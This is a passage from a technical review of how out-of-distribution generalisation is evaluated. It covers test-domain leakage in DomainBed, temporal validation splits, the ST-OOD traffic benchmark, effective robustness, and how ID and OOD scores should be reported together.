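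Oracle selection raised ERM's accuracy by 2.3 points, more than twice the largest gain from any algorithm. Researchers who tuned a new method on the test domain and its baseline on ID data could therefore report a two-point gain even if the method were no better. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited oracle selection to one evaluation on the test domain per hyperparameter setting, after training had finished. They ask researchers to label oracle results clearly and state how they limited access to the test data.

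In-distribution validation also beat leave-one-domain-out validation on several datasets, but that result isn't settled. Leave-one-domain-out did better in later experiments with linear models, whose complexity is easier to control.

### Remaining leaks in DomainBed

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, point out that developers can still use test results to narrow the range of settings before the official search begins. DomainBed also chooses new settings for each test domain, although a deployed model must handle many new domains with one set of weights.

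They propose testing each trained model on several domains, so that one choice has to suit all of them. They measured the leak as the accuracy gained by using oracle selection instead of ID validation. On three kinds of background from NICO++, a set of photographs sorted by setting, the leak fell from 1.26 points with one test domain per choice to 0.72 with three. On three other backgrounds it fell from 0.49 to 0.10. On DomainNet, a larger collection that mixes photographs and drawings, the leak fell from 0.82 to 0.53 in one group of domains and was negligible in the other.

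A second leak comes from pretraining. DomainBed starts from a network already trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet, and some test domains also consist of photographs. Yu and colleagues compared training the whole network on the source domains with training only its last layer, which leaves the pretrained features untouched:

| Test | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, pretrained with labels | 67.9% | 65.5% |
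| Office-Home, pretrained without labels (MoCo-v2) | 43.4% | 57.3% |
| PACS sketches, pretrained with labels | 45.9% | 77.1% |

On Office-Home, the pretrained features alone did better than features adapted to the source domains, so the score is a poor measure of how well an algorithm learns from those domains. On sketches, which look least like ImageNet, adaptation was essential. Yu and colleagues recommend comparing algorithms using pretraining without labels or no pretraining at all. When they retested ten algorithms under the new rules, the ranking changed. A developer who only wants the most accurate classifier should still keep the labelled pretraining, which scored 8 points higher on Office-Home.

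### Validation when the data are ordered in time

With timestamped data, developers usually validate on the most recent data before the test period. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, found that a random validation split worked better. They kept the later test period fixed and changed only how they split the earlier data. On TabReD, a collection of industrial tables with timestamped rows, the random split improved all 11 models, by 2.17% on average.

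The main reason is that a time-ordered validation set takes the newest data away from training. Suppose a company has data from January to October and will use its model in November and December:

| Validation split | Training data | Validation data | Gap between training and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-ordered | January–August | September–October | 2 months |
| Random | 80% of every month | 20% of every month | None |
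| Reversed | March–October | January–February | None |

All three train on about the same amount of data, but the time-ordered model has no training data from September and October. To isolate this effect, Cai and Ye kept the validation and test sets the same and moved only the training data closer to the test period. This improved three models by 1.62% on average. Making the interval between training and validation more like the interval between training and testing gave a smaller gain of 0.59%.

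The random split increased the variation between repeated runs by 154% on average. Cai and Ye therefore propose the reversed split, which gained 2.18% with only 17% more variation. It assumes that the data changes about as much over two months back in time as over two months forward. That is reasonable for steady trends and seasonal cycles, but not for sudden changes such as the start of a pandemic.

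None of this justifies a random test split. Forecasters who use a random validation split should assign whole days or weeks to either training or validation, because individual traffic windows overlap.

In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained on between 10,000 and about ten million rows from eight tasks, and chose settings and stopping points with either ID or OOD validation. For flight delays, the training and ID validation data came from 2016 to 2022, the OOD validation data from 2023 and the test data from 2024.

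With small training sets, choosing models by ID validation and by OOD validation gave similar OOD results. From about a million rows, the results diverged. On weather, flight delays and cooking times, neural networks chosen by ID validation kept improving on ID data but got worse on the OOD test, while those chosen by OOD validation generally improved or held steady. One reason is that ID validation increasingly selected large networks, although about 100,000 parameters were enough on most of the OOD tests. LightGBM, a decision-tree method, was less affected.

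The two studies are compatible because Rubachev and colleagues gave both rules the same training rows, whereas in Cai and Ye's comparison, validating on a later period removed the newest data from training. A later validation period is a better guide to the future when it doesn't take data away from training. A developer can try to get the benefits of both later validation and the newest training data by choosing the settings on the later period and then retraining on all the data, with the number of training steps fixed in advance.

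Rubachev and colleagues' OOD validation data is also unusually close to the test data on some tasks. For predicting cooking times, it covers the week just before the test period. For ranking search results, the validation and test data come from the same shifted collection, so selecting models on that validation data amounts to oracle selection.

They also varied which historical rows the models could train on, deliberately choosing unrepresentative ones:

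| Task | Training rows kept | What the rows lack |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | The newest 10%, from late spring | Other seasons, including the summer of the test |
| Flight delays | March–December 2020 | Years without the pandemic's early disruption |
| Cooking times | The oldest 25% | Recent orders |

TabPFN v3.5, a pretrained model that takes the training table as part of its input, eventually got worse on all three as its input included more of these rows. Adding validation rows to the input improved its scores but did not stop the decline. A neural network that used the validation rows only for selection was generally more stable. The weather case also limits the lesson from Cai and Ye, because the newest rows are a poor training set if they cover only one season.

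### ST-OOD's dropout experiment

Dropout sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero at each training step, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. Wang and colleagues applied it to the node embeddings in STID and Graph WaveNet. They tried 11 rates from 0 to 0.5 and plotted the in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) errors for each.

On the California flow data, moderate dropout cut STID's OOD RMSE from 54 to 24. On New York speeds, dropout cut the OOD RMSE by 1 and hardly changed the ID error. These results support the diagnosis that STID relies too much on what it learned about each sensor.

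This result does not show that a developer in 2016 could have reached 24, because the useful dropout rate can be identified only from the 2017 curve. Wang and colleagues report that dropout slightly harmed ID performance overall. On the California data, the ID RMSE changed by about 3 points from 23.21, probably for the worse, although they call the change an improvement in one sentence. If it did get worse, a developer using ID validation would have chosen little or no dropout.

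STID with dropout, at an ID RMSE of about 26, would also be no better in the training year than the plain MLP, which has no node embedding and scored 26.28. The MLP's OOD RMSE was 27.81, so leaving out the embedding gives most of the improvement without requiring a choice of dropout rate.

Developers also cannot assume that weakening the embedding always helps, since removing it made STID worse on the Chicago taxi data. A fairer experiment would choose the dropout rate on an earlier pair of years, for example by training on 2014 and validating on 2015, and then apply that rate unchanged to 2016 and 2017. Another option is to set a tolerance in advance, such as a 2% increase in ID validation error, and use the highest dropout rate that stays within it. On the California data, this would probably have helped Graph WaveNet more than STID, because dropout barely changed Graph WaveNet's ID error.

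### Baselines that get the same care

DomainBed's results depended on tuning ERM as carefully as its competitors. For traffic and other sensor networks, Martin and colleagues took similar care with ARIMA, a classical method that predicts a series from a weighted sum of its own past values and past forecast errors. They fitted a separate model for each node, searched for its settings automatically and gave it no more history than the graph networks received. On the traffic data they used a simpler version without the past forecast errors. They added smooth seasonal curves, called Fourier terms, for the time of year or day.

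| Data | Measure | Best linear model | Best graph network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly chickenpox cases | MSE | 0.728 | 0.779 |
| Wikipedia page views | MSE | 0.470 | 0.431 |
| Los Angeles speeds (METR-LA) | MAE | 3.75 | 2.88 |
| California flow (PEMS08) | MAE | 17.90 | 14.10 |

(MSE is the mean squared error, the square of the RMSE.) The linear models come close on the first two datasets and are clearly behind on traffic. ARIMA's win on chickenpox depended on seasonal terms, while most of the graph networks had no information about the time of year. Without those terms, ARIMA scored 0.827 and lost. On PedalMe, whose test lasts only three or four weeks, the linear models did much worse than the best graph network.

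The choice of baseline can change how useful a complex model appears. On PEMS08, Graph WaveNet's MAE of 14.67 is 35% lower than the 22.42 of a linear model without the time of day, but only 18% lower than the MAE of a linear model that includes it. Reporting only the first comparison would make the graph network look nearly twice as useful. OOD benchmarks have the same problem, so their simple baselines need the same inputs and tuning effort as the new method.

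Data preparation can distort the comparison too. Martin and colleagues found that PyTorch Geometric Temporal, a widely used software library, supplies the chickenpox data as weekly changes. For example, counts of 10, 12, 15 and 11 become 2, 3 and −4. This differencing removes slow movements and amplifies week-to-week noise.

Martin and colleagues trained 13 models on both the original counts and the differenced data, and measured how far test error exceeded training error, in per cent. For DCRNN, the graph network from the METR-LA paper, the gap was 8.6% on the original counts and 21.8% on the differences. They write that the gap was worse on the differenced data for 12 of the 13 models, but their printed figures show this for only 11, all of them neural networks. The gap was slightly smaller for the two ARIMA models. Someone who used the library's differenced version might blame a distribution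 shift for a gap that comes largely from the data format.

### Adding OOD methods to traffic models

A method designed for distribution shift should also have to beat simple alternatives. In *Efficient Prompt Learning for Traffic Forecasting*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) combined two such methods, CauSTG and invariant risk minimisation (IRM), with four traffic models on five Californian datasets. IRM looks for relationships that hold across several training environments. They report no consistent improvement from either method, and in some cases the error rose.

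Their figures are somewhat more favorable than that summary. By MAE, CauSTG improved on the basic model in 16 of the 20 combinations and IRM in 17, and every failure involved the same model, AGCRN. But fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model on the latest two weeks of training data, beat both methods in 17 of the 20. The basic model is also a weak baseline, because Zhang and colleagues describe it as trained from scratch on those two weeks alone. The tests use the standard short time gaps, so they show little about larger shifts.

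### How many runs to compare

Differences of a few per cent can come from the random starting point of training, so each model needs several runs. ST-OOD uses two, while Martin and colleagues and Rubachev and colleagues use ten. If the errors have a standard deviation of s across runs, the usual 95% confidence interval for their average is about ±9s with two runs and ±0.7s with ten.

Repeating only the final training leaves out the randomness in the selection. If a different random search would have picked a different learning rate, ten runs at the chosen rate will make the method look more consistent than it is. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz avoid this by repeating the search as well. If that takes too much compute, a developer can still try the same number of settings for every method and report that number with the scores.

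## Reporting in-distribution and out-of-distribution results together

In the ST-OOD paper, Wang and colleagues propose that a robust method must do well on in-distribution (ID) data and remain stable on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Both scores must come from the same trained model, because testing a retrained copy hid most of the drop in ID performance on VQA-CP.

The California flow data show how each number can mislead when it stands alone. These are the MAEs of three forecasters trained on 2016 data:

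| Model | ID (2016) | OOD (2017) | Performance drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| STID | 14.27 | 36.76 | 22.49 |
| Plain MLP | 16.07 | 16.23 | 0.16 |
| STONE | 17.84 | 17.85 | 0.01 |

STID has the best ID score. STONE has the smallest drop in performance from ID to OOD, but it is worse than the MLP in both years. The MLP has the best OOD score and may well be the right choice here, but that score doesn't show that its error is 1.80 vehicles per reading higher than STID's for as long as conditions stay the same. An OOD score for a single known shift also favours methods tuned to that shift.

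Wang and colleagues don't define "stable". If it means a small drop from the in-distribution score to the OOD score, a model can qualify because the later test is easier, as probably happened with the New York speeds. Comparing the OOD score with that of a control model trained on the target distribution avoids this problem, but ST-OOD has no such control.

As a pass mark, the standard would also reject nearly everything. None of the 13 forecasters in the main ST-OOD comparison has both a low ID error and a low OOD error on the flow data. It is more useful to discard every model that another model beats on both scores. Three remain:

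| Model | ID MAE | OOD MAE |
|---|---|---|
| STAEformer (a transformer with learned sensor embeddings) | 13.52 | 31.39 |
| Graph WaveNet | 14.66 | 25.41 |
| Plain MLP | 16.07 | 16.23 |

STID drops out because STAEformer beats it in both years. Choosing among the other three depends on how often conditions will change.

### The break-even share

Suppose a share p of future hours resembles the OOD test and the rest resemble the ID test. A model's expected error is then

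(1 − p) · ID error + p · OOD error

Let model A have the lower ID error and model B the lower OOD error. Setting their expected errors equal and solving for p gives

p* = (ID_B − ID_A) / [(ID_B − ID_A) + (OOD_A − OOD_B)]

Above p*, model B is the better choice. If one model wins on both scores, there is no break-even point.

On the flow data, STID and the MLP have equal average error when the share of shifted data is p* = 1.80 / (1.80 + 20.53), or about 8%. For pedestrian counts in Zurich, STID's MAE rises from 27.85 in-distribution to 38.54 OOD, and the MLP's rises from 33.36 to 36.39. The MLP's error again rises less and is lower OOD, but p* = 5.51 / (5.51 + 2.15), or about 72%, so STID is the better choice for a planner in Zurich unless more than that share of the data is shifted.

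The share can also be a probability. If a highway agency thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that next year's traffic will differ from this year's as much as 2017's did from 2016's, the MLP has the lower expected error.

The answer can depend on the error measure. MAPE can go into the formula directly, but RMSEs have to be squared first, because mean squared errors, unlike RMSEs, average in proportion to the number of examples in each set.

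| Data | p* by MAE | p* by MAPE | p* by squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| California flow | 8% | 6% | 7% |
| Zurich pedestrians | 72% | 20% | STID better in both years |

The flow result is about the same by every measure. In Zurich the MLP probably does better at quiet counting points, which affect MAPE most, and worse at the busiest ones, which affect squared error most. Squared error is the better measure for a city that wants to manage crowds.

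The Zurich figure is also less certain. Wang and colleagues trained each model twice and don't report the spread between runs. If the OOD gap of 2.15 were off by up to 1, p* could be anywhere from 64% to 83%. The same error on the flow data would move p* by less than half a percentage point.

Of the other four datasets, only New York speed has a break-even point, at 26%. STID had the lower MAE in both years on the helpline, taxi and bicycle data.

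The value of p* also depends on which models are compared, and it rises to 14% on the flow data when STAEformer replaces STID. Graph WaveNet does not have the lowest expected error at any share, but an agency that could not accept an error above 26 might still pick it for having the best ID score within that limit.

A long run of bad forecasts can produce the same expected error as many slightly worse ones. At a 5% share of shifted hours, STID has an average error of 15.4 and the MLP 16.1, but STID misses by about 37 vehicles during the shifted hours. If those are the hours when a road closes, the agency may prefer the MLP. Because the true readings arrive within the hour, the agency can also run both models, track their recent errors and switch to the MLP when STID starts to do worse.

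### Do OOD methods win by underfitting?

Wang and colleagues argue that some OOD methods generalise better because they underfit, meaning they learn less from the training data. They base this on a comparison of STID with STONE, CauSTG and CaST. CaST is a forecaster that tries to separate the influence of changing conditions from the underlying signal.

The printed errors of these three methods have an unusual pattern. The table gives ratios between their MAEs, with the ratio of the MLP to STID for comparison:

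| Ratio of MAEs | Helpline | Bicycles | Flow | Pedestrians | Speed | Taxis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CauSTG / CaST, ID | 1.098 | 1.096 | 1.097 | 1.097 | 1.098 | 1.097 |
| CauSTG / CaST, OOD | 1.097 | 1.098 | 1.098 | 1.098 | 1.098 | 1.098 |
| STONE / CaST, ID | 0.752 | 0.753 | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| STONE / CaST, OOD | 0.791 | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.792 |
| MLP / STID, ID | 1.048 | 1.054 | 1.126 | 1.198 | 1.131 | 1.200 |
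| MLP / STID, OOD | 1.031 | 1.005 | 0.442 | 0.944 | 0.722 | 1.126 |

CauSTG's error is about 1.10 times CaST's on every dataset in both years. STONE's error is about 0.75 times CaST's in the training year and 0.79 times in the later year. The RMSE ratios are the same, and the MAPE ratios are roughly similar. The MLP and STID are closely related, yet the ratio of their errors ranges from 0.44 to 1.20.

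Results from different models trained on bicycle hires, helpline calls and highway traffic would not normally keep fixed ratios to two or three digits, so we can't treat the three rows in the October 2024 version of the paper as independent measurements. The ratios alone don't show how the pattern arose. Anyone who needs these figures should rerun the methods or look for the original outputs.

Without those rows, the paper has no usable evidence that OOD methods underfit or do worse than STID on these tests. The STONE row in the flow table above illustrates a stable but poor model and should not count as a finding about STONE. These rows don't affect the comparison of the other 13 models, the effect of removing STID's node embedding, or the case for reporting both scores.

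Even at face value, the printed numbers only partly support the underfitting claim. On the helpline data, STONE's ID error is 3% higher than STID's, but its OOD error is 16% lower. That would be a good tradeoff and little evidence of underfitting.

A direct test of underfitting would compare the method with an ordinary model weakened to the same ID score. Suppose a robust forecaster has an ID error of 18. The researcher stops training STID, the ordinary model, when its ID error is also 18, then measures both on the later year. If they do equally well, the method provides no benefit beyond that of early stopping.

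### Effective robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) describes two classifiers, one that falls from 80% accuracy to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted data, but it loses 14 points, whereas the first loses 5. Taori and colleagues call the first more robust and want a measure that separates robustness from ordinary accuracy.

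The drop from ID to OOD accuracy usually changes with ID accuracy, even among ordinary models, so it is not a fair measure of robustness. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models on pairs of ID and OOD test sets. On many pairs, the models' ID and OOD accuracies fell almost exactly on a line after both were rescaled with the probit function, Φ⁻¹. This function converts a percentage into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

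The linear fit between in-distribution and out-of-distribution results was very close for ImageNet and the replicated test set of Recht and colleagues (R² = 0.996 over 219 models), and for satellite images from later years (R² = 0.984 over 162 models). Changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data changed its results but kept it on the line.

As an invented example, suppose ordinary models follow the line Φ⁻¹(OOD) = Φ⁻¹(ID) − 0.5.

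| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Drop (points) | Distance above the line (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, small | 84.1% | 69.1% | 15.0 | 0 |
| Ordinary, large | 97.7% | 93.3% | 4.4 | 0 |
| With a robustness method | 84.1% | 75.0% | 9.1 | 5.9 |

The large model has a much smaller drop than the small one, although both are ordinary models on the same line. Taori and colleagues call the last column *effective robustness*. If β(x) is the OOD accuracy that ordinary models reach at ID accuracy x, then

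effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy)

A second measure, *relative robustness*, shows whether a robustness method improves a model's OOD accuracy. It is the model's OOD accuracy with the method minus its OOD accuracy without it. If the method in the last row had been applied to the large model, relative robustness would be 75.0 − 93.3 = −18.3 points, and the method would not be worth using. Taori and colleagues ask for both measures to be positive.

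*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* evaluated 204 ImageNet models against a trend line that predicts a standard model's accuracy on shifted data from its ImageNet accuracy. Few models were above the line, or had "effective robustness", on photographs with natural shifts. Some models trained on far more data did, but only by 1 to 2 points in the cases the paper lists for ImageNetV2, a replication of the ImageNet test set. Another network, trained on 300 million images, was 0.23 points below the line. Models trained to resist adversarial perturbations had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video dataset, where each classifier is scored on its worst prediction among neighbouring frames. But their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points, meaning they were less accurate on those frames than the ordinary networks.

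Measuring effective robustness requires a line that fits the ID and OOD accuracies of a collection of ordinary models, and some shifts don't produce one. On Camelyon17, where the OOD tissue images come from a held-out hospital, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracy anywhere from about 50% (no better than guessing, since the task has two classes) to 95%. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the variation. For camera-trap photographs from new locations, Miller and colleagues had to fit separate lines to pretrained networks (R² = 0.881) and those trained from scratch (R² = 0.536). A paper that reports effective robustness should therefore also show the fitted line, the models used to fit it and the quality of the fit.

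### When a better ID score goes with a worse OOD score

The ID score is a good guide to the OOD ranking when the two scores rise together across models. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) shows that OOD scores can also fall as ID scores rise, and that earlier studies could miss this because of the models they chose.

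One study started with ten networks that the Camelyon17 designers had trained from different random starts. It retrained only the last layer of each network, for one to ten passes through the data, with ten seeds. Within almost every network, more training raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy. A second set of models, trained with a penalty that pushes them to rely on different features from one another, covered a wider range of accuracies and made this inverse relationship much clearer.

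They then plotted only the models trained for ten passes, with all ten networks in one chart. The slope disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with the same ID accuracy and very different OOD accuracy, as in an earlier study that had reported no trade-off. They also tested five more datasets and found inverse patterns of varying strength on four.

In the ST-OOD flow results, ID and OOD errors have a correlation of about 0.7 across the ten of the 13 forecasters that use information about individual sensors or the links between them. Adding the other three, which use only a sensor's own readings (the MLP, WaveNet and the LSTM), changes the correlation to about −0.2, because those three have the highest ID errors and the lowest OOD errors. Thirteen models are too few for a precise estimate, but a researcher who had tested only the first ten would have concluded that models with lower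 ID error tend to have lower OOD error. Wang and colleagues saw the same contrast when they tested on later years of PEMS data, where an LSTM kept its score and the graph models got worse.

Teney and colleagues list five patterns that a plot of ID against OOD accuracy can show, four of them from the earlier study. The last column adds what each one implies for a results table:

| Pattern across models | Explanation | What to report |
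|---|---|---|
| Both rise together | Mild shift | Distance from the line as well as both scores |
| Same ID score, varied OOD scores | Several solutions fit the training data equally well | Many seeds, with their spread |
| Low OOD scores throughout | Shift too severe for anything to transfer | That no model works, before any ranking |
| No clear trend | Several solutions, on a task that is harder to learn | Many seeds and more kinds of model |
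| OOD falls as ID rises | Training rewards a pattern that misleads after the shift | Both scores at several stages of training |

In the last case, choosing models by ID validation will never find the best OOD model, but that doesn't justify choosing by the OOD test. Developers can fix the stopping rule in advance, report the model it selects, and publish the scores from the other stages beside it. This shows readers the trade-off without inflating the headline score.

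### Benchmarks that leave the shortcut intact

An upward line may also come from the benchmark. For example, an invented classifier tells cows from camels by the background (grass or sand) in a share w of the pictures and by the animal in the rest. Judging by the animal is right 85% of the time everywhere. Judging by the background is right for 95% of pictures from the training sources, 40% of the OOD pictures in benchmark 1, and 90% of those in benchmark 2.

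| Share decided by background | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy, benchmark 1 | OOD accuracy, benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| 1 | 95% | 40% | 90% |

In benchmark 2, the shortcut is less reliable out of distribution, but it still predicts the label better than the animal's appearance does. Models that rely on it more therefore have higher ID and OOD accuracy, so the benchmark gives better scores for the behavior that OOD researchers want to detect. In benchmark 1, relying more on the shortcut moves ID and OOD accuracy in opposite directions.

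Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, make this argument in general form. They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on an unstable pattern, and show that the upward line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still have the line. They conclude that these datasets are misspecified, meaning unsuited to testing whether a model avoids such patterns. (Teney and colleagues use the same word for a training objective that conflicts with OOD performance.)

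Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to find collapsed lungs in medical images. Many of the positive images contained a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that uses the tube as a shortcut does well on such data but misses untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. The model will also have a high OOD score if the test hospital's images contain the tubes.

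The proposed remedy is to prefer benchmarks where out-of-distribution accuracy does not rise linearly with in-distribution accuracy, and to look for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break old patterns. By this standard, ST-OOD's four pandemic datasets are useful. But they are a poor guide to an ordinary year, so whether to use them depends on whether the benchmark is meant to expose reliance on unstable patterns or to estimate the error users will see.

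A lack of linear correlation between ID and OOD scores does not prove that a benchmark tests for shortcuts, since very noisy OOD scores would also remove the correlation. A collection of datasets on which models with better ID scores fail also cannot show how common harmful shortcuts are, because the datasets were picked for their difficulty.

### Averages that hide a reversal

A single OOD set can contain both situations. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for examples on which better ID models do worse:

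1. Train a large and varied set of models on the ID data, from 710 to 4,200 per dataset.
2. Record which OOD examples each model gets right.
3. Search for a subset of a given size on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with ID accuracy.
4. Measure the correlation again with models that played no part in the search.

In a chest X-ray benchmark, where models learn from four collections and face a fifth, ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 OOD images, the correlation was −0.60. These are the largest subsets on which it stayed at about −0.3 or lower:

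| OOD data | Examples in the subset | Share of the OOD set |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue images, two hospitals | 60,000 and 35,000 | 41% and 27% |
| VLCS photographs | 800 | 30% |
| Camera-trap photographs | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS sketches | 250 | 6% |

ID accuracy can correlate negatively with accuracy on three-quarters of the OOD data and still correlate positively with overall OOD accuracy, because a correlation doesn't measure the size of the change. Suppose 10 more points of ID accuracy went with a loss of 2 points on 77% of the images and a gain of 20 points on the other 23%. Overall OOD accuracy would then rise by 0.23 × 20 − 0.77 × 2, or about 3 points. A negative correlation on a large subset can therefore represent a small loss, so a report should also give the loss in points.

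Any search for bad subsets will find some, so the controls matter. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. On the examples that models got wrong most often, the correlation was near zero, which suggests that the search found more than hard or mislabelled pictures. The reversal also persisted, but was weaker, when the search and the check used models from different families.

Using the result is harder, because the subsets come from the models' own successes and failures, so a hospital cannot tell from them in advance which patients are at risk. Recorded diagnoses helped in the X-ray data, where one group of pleural conditions made up 68% of the subset and 61% of the whole. Attempts to describe the photograph subsets with language models gave inconsistent results. In the abstract of the published version, Salaudeen and colleagues state the general conclusion cautiously, writing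 that the positive correlation "can be" a product of averaging.

Pretraining can split a benchmark in a similar way. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) ask whether better benchmark results come from better methods or stronger pretrained networks. They found that methods did very well on the part of DomainBed that the pretrained network already handled, and poorly on the rest.

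Most teams cannot train thousands of models for every benchmark. Scoring recorded groups, such as hospitals, districts or hours of the day, is a check that takes less compute. These scores need an OOD column too, because the worst group's ID score may not hold on OOD data. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reports a test in which the link between a record's source and its label changes. Across five training runs, worst-group accuracy on ID data did not predict worst-group accuracy on OOD data. Five runs are few, but they are enough to show that the ID figure cannot simply replace the OOD one.

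### A model results table

Averages and ranks can hide large differences between models, as the ST-OOD results show. On the flow data, Wang and colleagues report an average increase in MAE of 134% over the 13 models, but the MLP's error rose by only 1% and that of STGCN, an early graph network, by more than 300%. STID has the best average OOD rank by MAE over the six datasets (3.67, against 4.33 for the MLP), but ranks ignore the size of the differences. In the later year, the MLP's error is at most 13% higher than STID's on the datasets where the MLP does worse, while STID's error is 6%, 38% and 126% higher on the datasets where STID does worse.

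A fuller report could look like the table below, with invented numbers. Four forecasters predict traffic flow at 200 detectors in 20 districts. Three learn from 2023 data, and the fourth repeats the reading from the same hour a week earlier. The ID test uses held-out days from across 2023, and the OOD test uses held-out days from every month of 2024. For the control, the researchers retrain each architecture on the other days of 2024. The entries are MAEs, averaged over ten training runs.

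| Model | ID | OOD | Drop | Control | Worst district, OOD | Worst month, OOD | Standard deviation over runs (ID / OOD) | Standard deviation over months (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same hour last week | 22.0 | 22.6 | 0.6 | None | 31 | 29 | None | 3.0 |
| Plain MLP | 16.0 | 16.5 | 0.5 | 16.2 | 21 | 19 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Model with node embeddings | 14.0 | 21.0 | 7.0 | 14.5 | 48 | 34 | 0.2 / 2.1 | 5.6 |
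| Robustness method | 18.0 | 18.0 | 0.0 | 17.9 | 23 | 21 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 1.3 |

The robustness method has no drop, but the MLP beats it on ID, on OOD and in the worst district and month. In the embedding model's control, 2024 was only 0.5 harder to forecast than 2023, so the shift accounts for the other 6.5 of the model's 7.0 drop. The embedding model's break-even share against the MLP is 2.0 / (2.0 + 4.5), or 31%.

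The embedding model's average OOD error of 21.0 also hides which districts have large errors. One district's error is 48, which may reflect a local problem such as a new road. If so, the city could keep using the model elsewhere. The standard deviation of 2.1 across runs matters because a city deploys one trained copy, not the average of ten. A copy with an OOD error of 23 would not be unusual, and its ID score would not reveal the higher error.

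The worst-district column partly reflects bad luck, since it reports the worst of 20 scores, and two models may have different worst districts. The researchers should therefore also publish the scores for all 20 districts. The column is meaningless with a single test unit, which is another reason to follow Yu and colleagues' advice to test on several domains.

For STID on the flow data, ST-OOD reports enough to fill in only the ID, OOD and drop columns. The control would need training data from 2017. The district and period scores could be computed from existing forecasts, and the spread would need only more training runs on the same data. The 13-day window is too short for monthly scores, but the period scores could be daily instead.

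Dhar and colleagues point out that reporting only scores can conceal how much tuning a model received, how the researchers computed the score and which examples the model got wrong. Publishing the error for each detector and day would show those mistakes. For 200 detectors over a year, that is a small file of 73,000 numbers per model, and any reader could use it to compute the error in the worst district, the spread between months or the break-even share for a mix of conditions that the researchers never considered.
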